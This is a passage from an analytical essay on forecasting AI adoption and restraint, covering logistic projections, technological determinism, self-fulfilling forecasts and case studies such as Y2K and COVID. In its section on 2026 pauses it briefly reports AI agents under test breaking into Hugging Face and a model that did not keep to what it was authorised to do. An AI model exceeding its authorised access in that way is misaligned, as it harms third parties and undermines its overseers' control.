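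The best-known precedent for slow diffusion is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned an overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Machines that needed the most power had to stand close to the engine. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts. They gained little, because the building and the order of the work were still arranged around the shaft.

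The large gains came when engineers gave machines their own motors and arranged them in the order in which materials moved through the factory. This required new buildings, different training and hiring, and more independence for workers, and firms could only find out what worked by trying it. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary of David's work, electricity didn't show up in the productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

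Most companies that use AI today seem to be at the stage of the factories that attached a large electric motor to the old shaft. Nairametrics reports that many of them use off-the-shelf tools for isolated tasks, and Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports that most have not reorganised their processes around AI. This is weak evidence for slow diffusion, because firms would look much the same in the early years of a fast transition.

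### Why it might be much faster

Unlike electricity, AI needs hardly any new equipment where people use it. AI companies have to build data centres, but an insurer whose clerks already have computers can give them a language model in an afternoon. In *AI in Canada*, an analysis for TD Economics, Hall (2026) writes that generative AI is spreading faster than earlier transformative technologies because the tools are cheap and easy to use. In the study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of US adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%.

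Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a personal computer was expensive and a chatbot can be free, so the comparison is a poor guide to how much people use either one. They are right, but the low price is also a reason to expect faster diffusion. Someone can try AI on a new task without a budget or a manager's approval, and a firm can run a hundred such trials for less than the price of one personal computer.

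AI can also do some of the work needed to put it to use. Many of the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated in 2023 needed extra software, and at the time that meant paying programmers to build it. A coding agent can now do part of that work, and the GitHub skill files show that people can set up some workflows by writing instructions in ordinary English. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that language models have made some products, such as translation apps, almost trivial to develop. But they deny that this is true of products where errors have serious consequences and developers can't simulate the real conditions, and the Epic case supports them on this point.

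Revenue growth is another reason to expect rapid change. OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, while the share of US firms using AI was growing at about 35% a year at around the same time, according to the Census Bureau. The comparison is loose, because many of OpenAI's customers are neither firms nor American, but it suggests that spending per user is rising much faster than the number of users. That would be good evidence that users are doing more with AI, although companies also spend heavily on experiments that they later abandon.

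AI use may also spread without old companies reorganising, because a new firm can arrange its work around AI from the start and take customers from firms that don't. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms already use AI more. In industries where new firms can enter cheaply, such as software or marketing, this could happen faster than existing firms can reorganise, but it won't speed up adoption much in hospitals or electricity networks.

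Perhaps the most important disagreement is about the kind of AI that companies will adopt. The electric motor was useful only once people had redesigned their work to suit it, and the same is true of a tool that does some of a clerk's tasks well and others badly. A system that could do the clerk's whole job, including asking colleagues for missing information, could take the clerk's place in the existing organisation, so managers would have less to redesign. Present systems can't do that yet, as their results on OpenAI's own research tasks show. The history of electricity is therefore a better guide to the next few years than to a period in which AI can do whole jobs.

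### More code and somewhat more software

Programming is the best place to look for early signs of fast diffusion, because programmers adopted AI sooner than almost anyone else. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads.

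A calculation shows how both of the first two numbers could be true. Suppose writing code used to take 36% of the time needed for a release, and the rest went to deciding what to make, reviewing the code, testing it and fixing what broke. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77%, of the time it used to. A team can then produce about 1/0.77 = 1.3 times as many releases. Even if writing code took no time at all, the team could produce only 1/0.64 = 1.56 times as many.

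Coding activity may also have increased because AI writes longer code for the same result, or because programmers save their work in smaller pieces. Neither would make the software do more. If unfinished projects are piling up, releases may catch up later. The flat downloads suggest that demand for new software is another limit, since people don't have more time to use apps just because more are made.

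The OECD expects something similar in other kinds of work. According to Nairametrics, it warns that better performance on individual tasks may not make a whole business more productive if other activities delay the result. The insurer's letters, for example, may still wait three days for a manager's signature. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, but for this reason it describes the gain as potential. Xinhua reports that the gain depends on AI being used more widely and intensively.

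A forecaster should therefore not treat a measure of activity as a measure of output. For software, that means tracking releases, sales or reported faults as well as lines of code. Few technologies have raised an industry's output by 30% in a few years, so that effect is also large, even if it looks small beside the 180%.

### Projecting the share of firms that use AI

The spread of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve. Adoption is slow while few people have seen the technology working, speeds up as they copy one another, and slows again when few potential users are left. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

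a(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where a is the share of firms using AI at time t, L is the ceiling that the share finally approaches, r is the speed of growth and m is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling.

The formula implies that the ratio of users to eventual users who have not yet started, a/(L − a), grows by the same factor over equal periods, so the Census Bureau's figures can be projected by hand. If every firm will eventually use AI, the ceiling L is 100%. The ratio is 18/82, or 0.220, at 18% and 22/78, or 0.282, at 22%, so it grew by a factor of 1.285 in eight months. It will be 1 when half of firms use AI. Growing from 0.282 to 1 is a 3.55-fold increase, which takes about five more eight-month periods, or about 40 months. Counting from August 2026, the curve reaches 50% around the end of 2029.

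Now suppose that 40% of firms never find a use for AI, so the ceiling is 60%. The ratios become 18/42 and 22/38, so the ratio grows faster, by a factor of 1.35 in eight months. But for 50% of firms to be using AI, the ratio would have to reach 50/10, or 5, because only a sixth of the eventual users would be left. That takes about 57 months, until spring 2031. The table adds two more ceilings.

| Ceiling | August 2027 | August 2028 | Reaches 50% |
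|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29% | 37% | End of 2029 |
| 80% | 29% | 37% | April 2030 |
| 60% | 29% | 35% | Spring 2031 |
| 40% | 28% | 32% | Never |

All four curves pass through both readings, 18% and 22%. The formula has three unknowns (L, r and m) and two readings can fix only two of them, so any ceiling above 22% allows a perfect fit. If surveys were exact, a third reading would determine the ceiling. But in August 2027 the highest and lowest of these curves will be only about a point and a half apart, and a one-point survey error is enough to mislead. With a ceiling of 100%, the curve would reach halfway in March 2031 if the second reading had been 21%, and in March 2029 if it had been 23%.

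A ceiling on adoption shows up in the data only after growth begins to slow, which on a logistic curve happens at half the ceiling. If the ceiling is 60% of firms, growth will slow after the share using AI passes 30%. Until then, the data look much as they would if every firm were going to adopt AI.

Evidence about the ceiling therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as from large firms, which started earlier. In 2025, 52% of large firms in OECD countries used AI, so a ceiling of 40% would require smaller firms to stop well below that level. That is possible, because smaller firms have fewer tasks for AI. A plumber with two employees, for example, has fewer letters to write. IT-Online also reports an OECD projection that AI use among large firms could be nearly 80% higher than the average for all firms by the end of the decade. Since use among large firms can't exceed 100%, the average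 could then be at most about 56%. That limit is still consistent with the first curve's date of 2029, though the OECD counts only firms with at least ten employees.

The ceiling on adoption can also move. In OECD countries, the share of people aged 55 to 74 who used the internet rose from 58% in 2015 to 87% in 2025. A forecaster who assumed in 2015 that most of the rest would never go online would have set the ceiling too low. Smartphones became common, and banks and government offices moved services online, which gave people who had seen no need for the internet a reason to use it. The 43% of older adults who now see no need for AI could change their minds in the same way.

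A forecaster can turn these projections into a forecast by giving each ceiling a probability. If the forecaster gives 30% to a ceiling of 100%, 30% to 80%, 25% to 60% and 15% to 40%, the chance that half of US firms will use AI by the end of 2030 is 60%, because only the first two curves reach 50% by then. Errors in the survey and changes in the pace of growth make the date less certain, and should pull the 60% towards 50%. With only two readings, the forecast depends more on the forecaster's judgement about the ceiling than on the curve.

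We could forecast this share correctly and still know very little about AI's effect on output. Suppose half of all workers are in firms that use AI. If they use it for 4% of their hours and produce 25% more in those hours, total output rises by 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.5%. If they use it for 40% of their hours and produce 50% more, it rises by 10%. The share is the same in both cases, so anyone forecasting growth or wages needs separate estimates of how many hours people will use AI for and how much more they will produce in each hour.

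## Allowing for uses that people forbid or hold back

Slow adoption only delays a profitable use of AI, but people can also decide against that use. For example, a regulator might forbid insurers to let a model reject claims, or a developer might keep a finished model to itself because it seems too dangerous to sell. A forecaster who ignores such decisions assumes that whatever is feasible and profitable will eventually be done. Several writers have defended this assumption, but usually with conditions that matter a great deal when a forecast includes a date.

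### The case for inevitability

Drexler thought that as long as competition continues, advances that promise "to improve life or to further military power will be virtually unstoppable", because anyone who declines them falls behind competitors who don't. He compared technology to a race in which natural law fixes the finish line but nobody can predict the runners' path or pace. He also wanted people to speed up some developments and slow others, so he didn't think the order of developments was fixed.

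The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, stated a similar idea more exactly and called it the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Even if nobody funds a particular line of research, progress elsewhere keeps making it easier, until a tiny effort is enough.

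Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if a capability is so difficult that no amount of effort would achieve it, or if people could develop it but never do. The conjecture gives no date, so it is as compatible with a capability arriving in 2300 as in 2030. It also covers only what humanity will be able to do, and people may obtain a capability without ever using it.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, make a much bolder claim. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that AI that replaces workers will inevitably arrive, because it will be far more competitive than AI that assists them. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can slow but not stop. They also point out that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha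 Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same process for smelting aluminium.

These examples show that a technology rarely depends on one inventor. If Bell had not worked on the telephone, Gray would probably have got the patent. But both men wanted to make a telephone and nobody was trying to stop them, so we can learn little from their case about technologies that most capable people would rather not build. In *Technocalvinism*, the entrepreneur Luke Drago replies that people can still choose which technologies to develop first, much as Drexler hoped. Mechanize also has a commercial interest in its conclusion, and its essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job.

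Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. This may be the most important point in the essay for a forecaster, because even if they are right about where technology eventually ends up, a forecast for 2030 depends on any delays and regulations along the way.

### Technologies that people turned down

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that it is common for people to hold back technologies. She lists several that seem to have progressed far more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria were killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also thinks economic incentives are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria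 in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people held back from a technology they could have expected to gain a lot from, because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) describes the case of nuclear power in detail. France embraced nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and came to rely on it for 70% of its electricity. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94% of voters rejected the plan.

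The United States allowed nuclear power, but its regulator kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and companies almost stopped building them. AI Impacts assumes that under better rules nuclear power could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so moving a fifth of that from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution. Replacing natural gas instead would save hardly any money.

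Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power is easy to give up because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants do the same job at a similar price. The figures support them, since $16 billion is about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity, too little to put the country at the mercy of its competitors.

Restraint in one country also did little to stop others. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports that American nuclear generation has been flat for two decades, while China's has grown by almost 800% from a very low base. The American restraint may be temporary. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes new interest in nuclear plants from technology companies that need power for AI, though delays and cost overruns have ended such revivals before.

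Human cloning is a harder case for determinists, because hardly anyone has pursued it. Grace notes that countries have held back from cloning people or altering their genes without explicitly agreeing to hold back, although these practices might make them more competitive. When a scientist in China edited the genes of human embryos that became babies, the authorities sent him to prison.

Barnett and colleagues admit that cloning looks like a counterexample, but they argue that it would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a meaningful advantage. Their reply is fair, because a government that cloned its best physicist would have to wait about 25 years to find out whether the clone would take up physics. Cloning therefore shows that nearly everyone may hold back from a technology whose benefits are slow and doubtful. It is much weaker evidence that they would hold back from an AI system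 that could pay for itself within a year.

Cooling the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere would be more tempting. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at a thousandth of that. Opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has largely prevented even the research. But nobody could charge everyone who benefited from the cooling, and AI Impacts thinks the main weakness of its cases is doubt about who would gain. It expects the gains from AI to be easier to capture.

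A forecaster also can't use either side's examples to estimate how often people resist a technology they have an incentive to develop, because Barnett and colleagues mostly chose technologies that people developed, whereas AI Impacts looked for ones they resisted. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases it has investigated and about a dozen it hasn't.

### When competition removes the choice

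Competition removes the choice to hold back a technology if adopters gain enough from it to take customers or territory from everyone else. This pressure works more reliably across the world and over decades than in one place for a few years. A monastery can do without electricity for a century if others defend the country around it. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up technology adoption, because countries don't want to be vulnerable to attack or coercion.

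How far this applies to AI depends on how much AI is worth. If Acemoglu's estimate is right, a country that did without AI for ten years would end up only about 0.7% poorer than its rivals, and might accept that loss. Aghion and Bunel's estimate would put the loss at about 7%. Barnett and colleagues expect advanced AI to bring rapid growth, so they have reason to think that no country could refuse it for long. Someone who rejects their view of growth has less reason to accept their determinism. Military uses need a separate estimate, since a rich country can still lose a war.

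Both sides cite nuclear weapons. Barnett and colleagues say that many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread, because nothing else is comparably powerful. Grace counts non-proliferation among the world's impressive acts of coordination. Nine countries have nuclear weapons and more than 180 don't, so a forecaster in 1950 would have been right to predict that several countries would have them, but not that most would. Someone forecasting a dangerous use of AI likewise has to specify whether they mean one user or many.

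Narayanan and Kapoor reject determinism on other grounds. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it rather than when developers create it. Companies, institutions and governments therefore have many opportunities to influence what happens, even if nobody can stop the research.

### Delay, restriction and abandonment

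People can delay a use, restrict it to certain users or abandon it for good, and each changes a forecast differently. Let F(t) be the probability that a use would have begun by time t if nobody held back. If restraint postpones it by d years, and there is also a probability q that people abandon it altogether, the forecast becomes

P(t) = (1 − q) F(t − d)

For illustration, suppose that without restraint the probability rises by 10 percentage points a year, starting from zero at the end of 2026.

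| Kind of restraint | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 90% |
| One-year delay | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| 20% chance of lasting abandonment | 16% | 32% | 72% |
| Licensed users only for two years: any use | 20% | 40% | 90% |
| Licensed users only for two years: use by anyone | 0% | 20% | 70% |

A one-year delay halves the probability for 2028 but reduces the probability for 2035 by only a ninth. The chance of abandonment reduces every probability by a fifth. Restricting the use to licensed users doesn't change when it begins, but it postpones general use. That postponement would matter a lot for a forecast about wages, but perhaps very little for one about scientific discoveries, which a few licensed laboratories could make.

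Delays can also prolong themselves by slowing improvement. According to AI Impacts, nuclear plants at first became cheaper each time total capacity doubled. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheap and safe. This may affect AI less, because a developer can keep improving a model that only its own staff use.

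### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company afterwards paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks.

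OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A delay of a few weeks could have determined whether it was right to forecast a release by the end of August, but made no difference to a forecast for the end of the year.

Astra is also an example of a company holding back a use. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests, although OpenAI plans to widen access. A forecast that a model would have these abilities by September 2026 would therefore have come true well before a forecast that any customer could use them.

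OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI shelved the release without giving a new date, so the model may be delayed or abandoned. OpenAI might also put the same abilities into a later model with a different name, so it is safer to forecast the release of those abilities than of this particular model.

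OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports a launch on 22 September, and 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) reports another on 30 September, though Google restricted access at first. These launches gave OpenAI's customers other models to switch to. They don't show that anyone sped up to exploit OpenAI's troubles, because both companies had presumably been preparing the models for months.

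The companies were partly protecting themselves, so these pauses are not clear cases of what AI Impacts calls resisted temptation. A model that breaks into other firms' computers can get its developer sued, and one that exceeds its instructions is a worse product. Grace argued in 2022 that there is no deep economic pressure to build AI that would harm its creators far more than it benefits them. The events of 2026 fit that argument well, but they are weak evidence of what a company would do with a model that was safe for its owner and harmful to everyone else. The agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise only at deployment.

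### What to ask about restraint

A forecaster should start with how many actors could go ahead. If five companies each have a 90% chance of holding back for a year, and decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With twenty companies it is 12%. Real decisions are rarely independent, because a law or a frightening accident can make everyone hold back together, as moral disapproval seems to have done with cloning. The number of actors also tends to grow, because a model that only the richest companies can train today will be cheaper to train in a few years.

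Restraint also depends on who makes the decision and what they would gain. AI Impacts thinks regulators can block very valuable technologies partly because people blame them for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving something useful. An AI company's managers, by contrast, share in the profits from a release, so restraint is likely to be firmer where an outside body has to give permission.

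Restraint is also more likely to last if others can see a breach. Anyone can notice a nuclear plant under construction, but AI Impacts warns that a data centre training a new AI may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. Copying is even harder to police. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, but according to Barnett and colleagues the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Restrictions on an AI model could fail in the same way if its developer lets people download it.

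The longer restraint has to last, the less likely it is to hold. If it has a 3% chance of ending in any month, it has a 69% chance of lasting one year but only a 16% chance of lasting five. That monthly risk need not stay constant. Objecting to Mechanize's essay, the researcher Jan Kulveit argues that humanity's ability to act together could change, in which case restraint might last longer than past experience suggests.

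Forecasters also need to check what the law will require on the forecast date, which may differ from what politicians have announced. The accord that Donald Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Forecasters who had counted on those rules to hold back a use of AI in early 2027 would have to revise their forecasts.

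## Allowing for forecasts that change what they forecast

People sometimes hold a technology back, or protect themselves against it, because a forecast alarmed them. If a respected forecaster tells hospitals that hackers using AI will probably shut several of them down next year, the hospitals may secure their computers and the attacks may fail. So the forecaster has to decide whether the published probability should allow for that response.

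In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) described an imaginary bank that was sound until a rumour spread in 1932 that it was about to fail. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed. Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for a belief that is false at first and comes true because people act on it. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling in a weaker sense, by making an outcome more likely. In a footnote, Merton mentioned the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which fails because people act on it and is now usually called a self-defeating forecast.

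Self-fulfilling prophecies are hard to expose because the prophet can point to what happened as proof. Merton looked for places where people had stopped acting on the belief. Many white American trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they believed Black workers were strikebreakers. Thousands of Black workers, shut out of the unions and many jobs, could hardly refuse the work that strikes left open. In industries where unions had begun to admit them, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared. Comparing people who acted on a forecast with people who didn't is also the most useful way to examine a warning that seems to have prevented what it predicted.

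### When a published forecast can be accurate

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a forecast that changes people's behaviour can still be right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain their answer. Let p be the published probability of an event, and g(p) the event's probability once people have read the forecast and responded. The forecast is accurate only if

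p = g(p)

Suppose the chance of a serious attack on hospitals is 60% if nobody expects one, and every ten percentage points in the published forecast prompt enough repairs to lower that chance by five points. If the published forecast is p, the true probability is then g(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. A forecast of 60% would be wrong, because the repairs would lower the probability to 30%. A forecast of 30% would also be wrong, because fewer hospitals would make repairs and the probability would be 45%. The only accurate forecast is 40%, the solution of p = 0.6 − 0.5p. A forecaster who started at 60% and kept correcting the number after each response would publish 60%, 30%, 45%, 37.5% and so on, getting closer to 40% each time.

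Now suppose that hospitals do nothing on their own, but a regulator orders repairs if the published probability of an attack is at least 50%. The chance of an attack is 60% without the order and 10% with it. No published number can be accurate, because publishing a number below 50% leaves the chance at 60%, and publishing 50% or more lowers it to 10%.

The two cases differ because the hospitals respond gradually and the regulator's response jumps. On a graph of g(p) against p, accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal, where g(p) = p. The curve must start on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and end on or below it at p = 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. A continuous curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, but the regulator's curve jumps over it at 50%.

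Continuity is a reasonable assumption when many people respond and each has a different threshold. If the single regulator were replaced by a thousand hospitals, with thresholds spread evenly between 40% and 60%, g would fall from 0.6 to 0.1 over that range, and a forecast of about 46% would be accurate. But correcting the forecast step by step would not lead to that value, because the response is so steep that each correction would overshoot.

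An accurate forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how everyone will respond, including how much they will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved models of an economy, an accurate public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

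Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, so a forecast of heavy traffic tends to defeat itself. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. If they fully believe the forecaster, either "the bank will fail" or "the bank will survive" can prove accurate, so the forecaster in effect chooses the outcome.

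### Forecasts that a computer makes by the thousand

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought this problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. In their example, a bank's model predicts that a customer may default on a loan, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model performatively stable if it is still the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Repeatedly retraining the model on new data leads to a stable one if certain mathematical conditions hold and the data don't respond too strongly to changes in the model. The forecaster who got closer and closer to 40% was doing the same thing.

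Randomising forecasts can solve even the problem of the regulator's jump. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that randomised forecasts can match outcomes on average however people respond. In the regulator example, a forecaster could publish 49% on 78% of occasions and 50% on the rest. The average forecast and the frequency of attacks would both be about 49%. This could work for a website that makes thousands of predictions a day, but not for someone issuing a single warning.

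Perdomo also shows that a forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Suppose that publishing a 50% chance of a bank run makes depositors so nervous that a run happens half the time, while publishing 0% keeps them calm and no run happens. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the first leaves people unable to tell whether a run will happen.

Scoring forecasters on their accuracy can make matters worse. As a reader explains in a comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a forecaster who affects the outcome can improve a score by making the outcome easier to predict. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an attack as 1 and no attack as 0, so lower is better. In the hospital example, publishing the accurate 40% gives an expected score of 0.240. Publishing 42.5% gives 0.239, because it frightens a few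 more hospitals into making repairs, which makes an attack less likely and the outcome easier to predict. The gain is tiny here, but it would be larger if people responded more strongly.

### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In November 1997 an economist told Congress that the odds of a recession in 2000 were 40%. Americans spent an estimated $100 billion on the problem, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, describes hundreds of mostly minor faults, including late Medicare payments, double billing by some credit-card companies and trouble with a spy satellite. The committee concluded that the spending had been necessary. The White House's coordinator, John Koskinen, said in an interview, *What Happened to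 Y2K?* (2000), that the lack of serious trouble showed how well the repairs had worked.

If repairs alone explained why Y2K caused so little trouble, countries that made fewer repairs should have had more. In September 1999 the same Senate committee was particularly worried about China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) reports that Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999 and that Italians repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. None of these countries suffered serious failures. Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted, and that organisations could have left most systems alone until something broke.

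Defenders of the repairs had several answers. The consultancy GartnerGroup, cited in Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, said the £1.6 million widely quoted as the Italian government's spending covered only the running costs of its coordinating committee. The head of New Zealand's Y2K commission told Barton of the *New Zealand Herald* that countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam depended much less on technology. The Senate committee, which found the results abroad "somewhat surprising", suggested that countries had made more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised, and had worked faster by learning from those that started earlier.

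Quiggin replies that Italy was full of computers, and that old software should have caused the most trouble in less advanced countries. He also asks why Australia didn't wait and learn from others too. This point is weaker, because if every country had waited, none could have learned from the others.

The most telling evidence concerns embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts. The gloomiest forecasts depended on these chips because nobody could replace them all in time. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% would fail. According to the Senate committee, tests near the end of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%, 2,000 to 3,000 times lower. Repairs are unlikely to explain a difference that large, so the forecasters seem to have been wrong about the chips.

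The warnings about payroll and accounting software look more justified. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Koskinen chaired, cited surveys in which over 70% of companies had experienced date-related faults before the new year. Most companies fixed them without the public noticing. This shows that the faults were real, but as Quiggin points out, it also shows that many firms could cope by fixing them as they appeared.

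Estimates of the waste vary accordingly. Barton reports that the research company IDC put overspending at $70 billion worldwide. Quiggin cites total spending of as much as $500 billion, and IDC's figure would be only 14% of that. On this evidence, the warning about office software helped prevent the failures it predicted, while the warning that lifts, power stations and air traffic control would fail together was mostly false from the start.

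### Imperial College's projection

On 16 March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published a projection that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no measures and people did not change their behaviour. The researchers called this scenario unlikely, so it was a projection and not a forecast. They also estimated that isolating the sick and protecting the old would roughly halve the deaths, and that much stricter measures would prevent far more.

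Britain went into lockdown a week later. More than 150,000 people in the United Kingdom died with COVID-19 over the next two years, with vaccines available from December 2020. The model's figure of 510,000 deaths applied only if nobody did anything, so the gap between the two figures neither refutes nor confirms the model, although critics have used it to argue that the model was wrong.

The assumptions behind the number are easier to check. In the model, 81% of the population caught the virus and 0.9% of those infected died. For 66 million people, that gives about 480,000 deaths, close to the published figure. An antibody survey by another Imperial team later found that about 6% of adults in England had been infected by the summer of 2020, and estimated that about 0.9% of infected people had died, which matches the model's fatality rate. The 81% is much harder to test, because no large population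 carried on as normal.

Sweden is the nearest comparison. It never ordered people to stay at home, and it kept restaurants and primary schools open, though it banned large gatherings and asked people to keep their distance. At the rate Imperial projected for Britain, Sweden would have had about 80,000 deaths. It had about 10,000 by the end of 2020. Voluntary caution and mild restrictions seem to have prevented most of the deaths projected in the worst scenario. Stricter rules like Norway's probably helped too, since Sweden's death rate that year was around ten times as high.

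So comparing the projected 510,000 deaths with the actual number greatly exaggerates what the lockdown achieved, because frightened people would still have stayed at home without one. The projection was also not the only reason people changed their behaviour in response to the epidemic, since they were watching Italy's hospitals fill up.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Before the 2024 elections, many people feared a flood of deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings and images made with AI. That January, the World Economic Forum's survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

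Governments and companies did act. American regulators declared in February that AI-generated voices in automated calls were illegal, and about twenty technology companies promised to fight deceptive election content. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates in the month before the US election.

The predicted flood of AI election misinformation did not come. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related misinformation that its fact-checkers identified. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive. They thought most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI.

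The warnings probably didn't prevent much. People whom ChatGPT refused could use a free image generator instead, so the refusals mainly stopped those who weren't trying very hard. If countermeasures had made the difference, deepfakes should have done more harm in countries with weaker rules, and there is little sign that they did. A simpler explanation is that fakes rarely change votes, because people tend to believe the ones that match what they already think, and that deepfakes added little because editing a real video was already easy. The warnings may still have made voters more suspicious of fakes, but suspicious voters may also dismiss genuine recordings.

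### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was very good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in widely used software. It gave access only to about a dozen companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to some forty other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that an early version of the model had found in the Firefox browser.

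In this case, the warning and the response came at the same time, which makes the forecast particularly hard to test. Anyone can count the 271 repaired flaws, but not the attacks those repairs prevented, because criminals might never have found most of the flaws. A repair could even increase the danger for people who haven't updated, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see where the flaw was.

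Counting later attacks would not show whether the warning was justified either. There might be few because of the repairs, the restricted access, or criminals' preference for stolen passwords, or many because attackers used another company's model. It is also unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test, should count as the kind of attack people feared. Comparing programs that Anthropic's partners checked with similar programs that nobody checked would be more useful. If attackers using AI broke into the unchecked programs much more often, the warning would look justified.

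### Whether AI forecasts fulfil themselves

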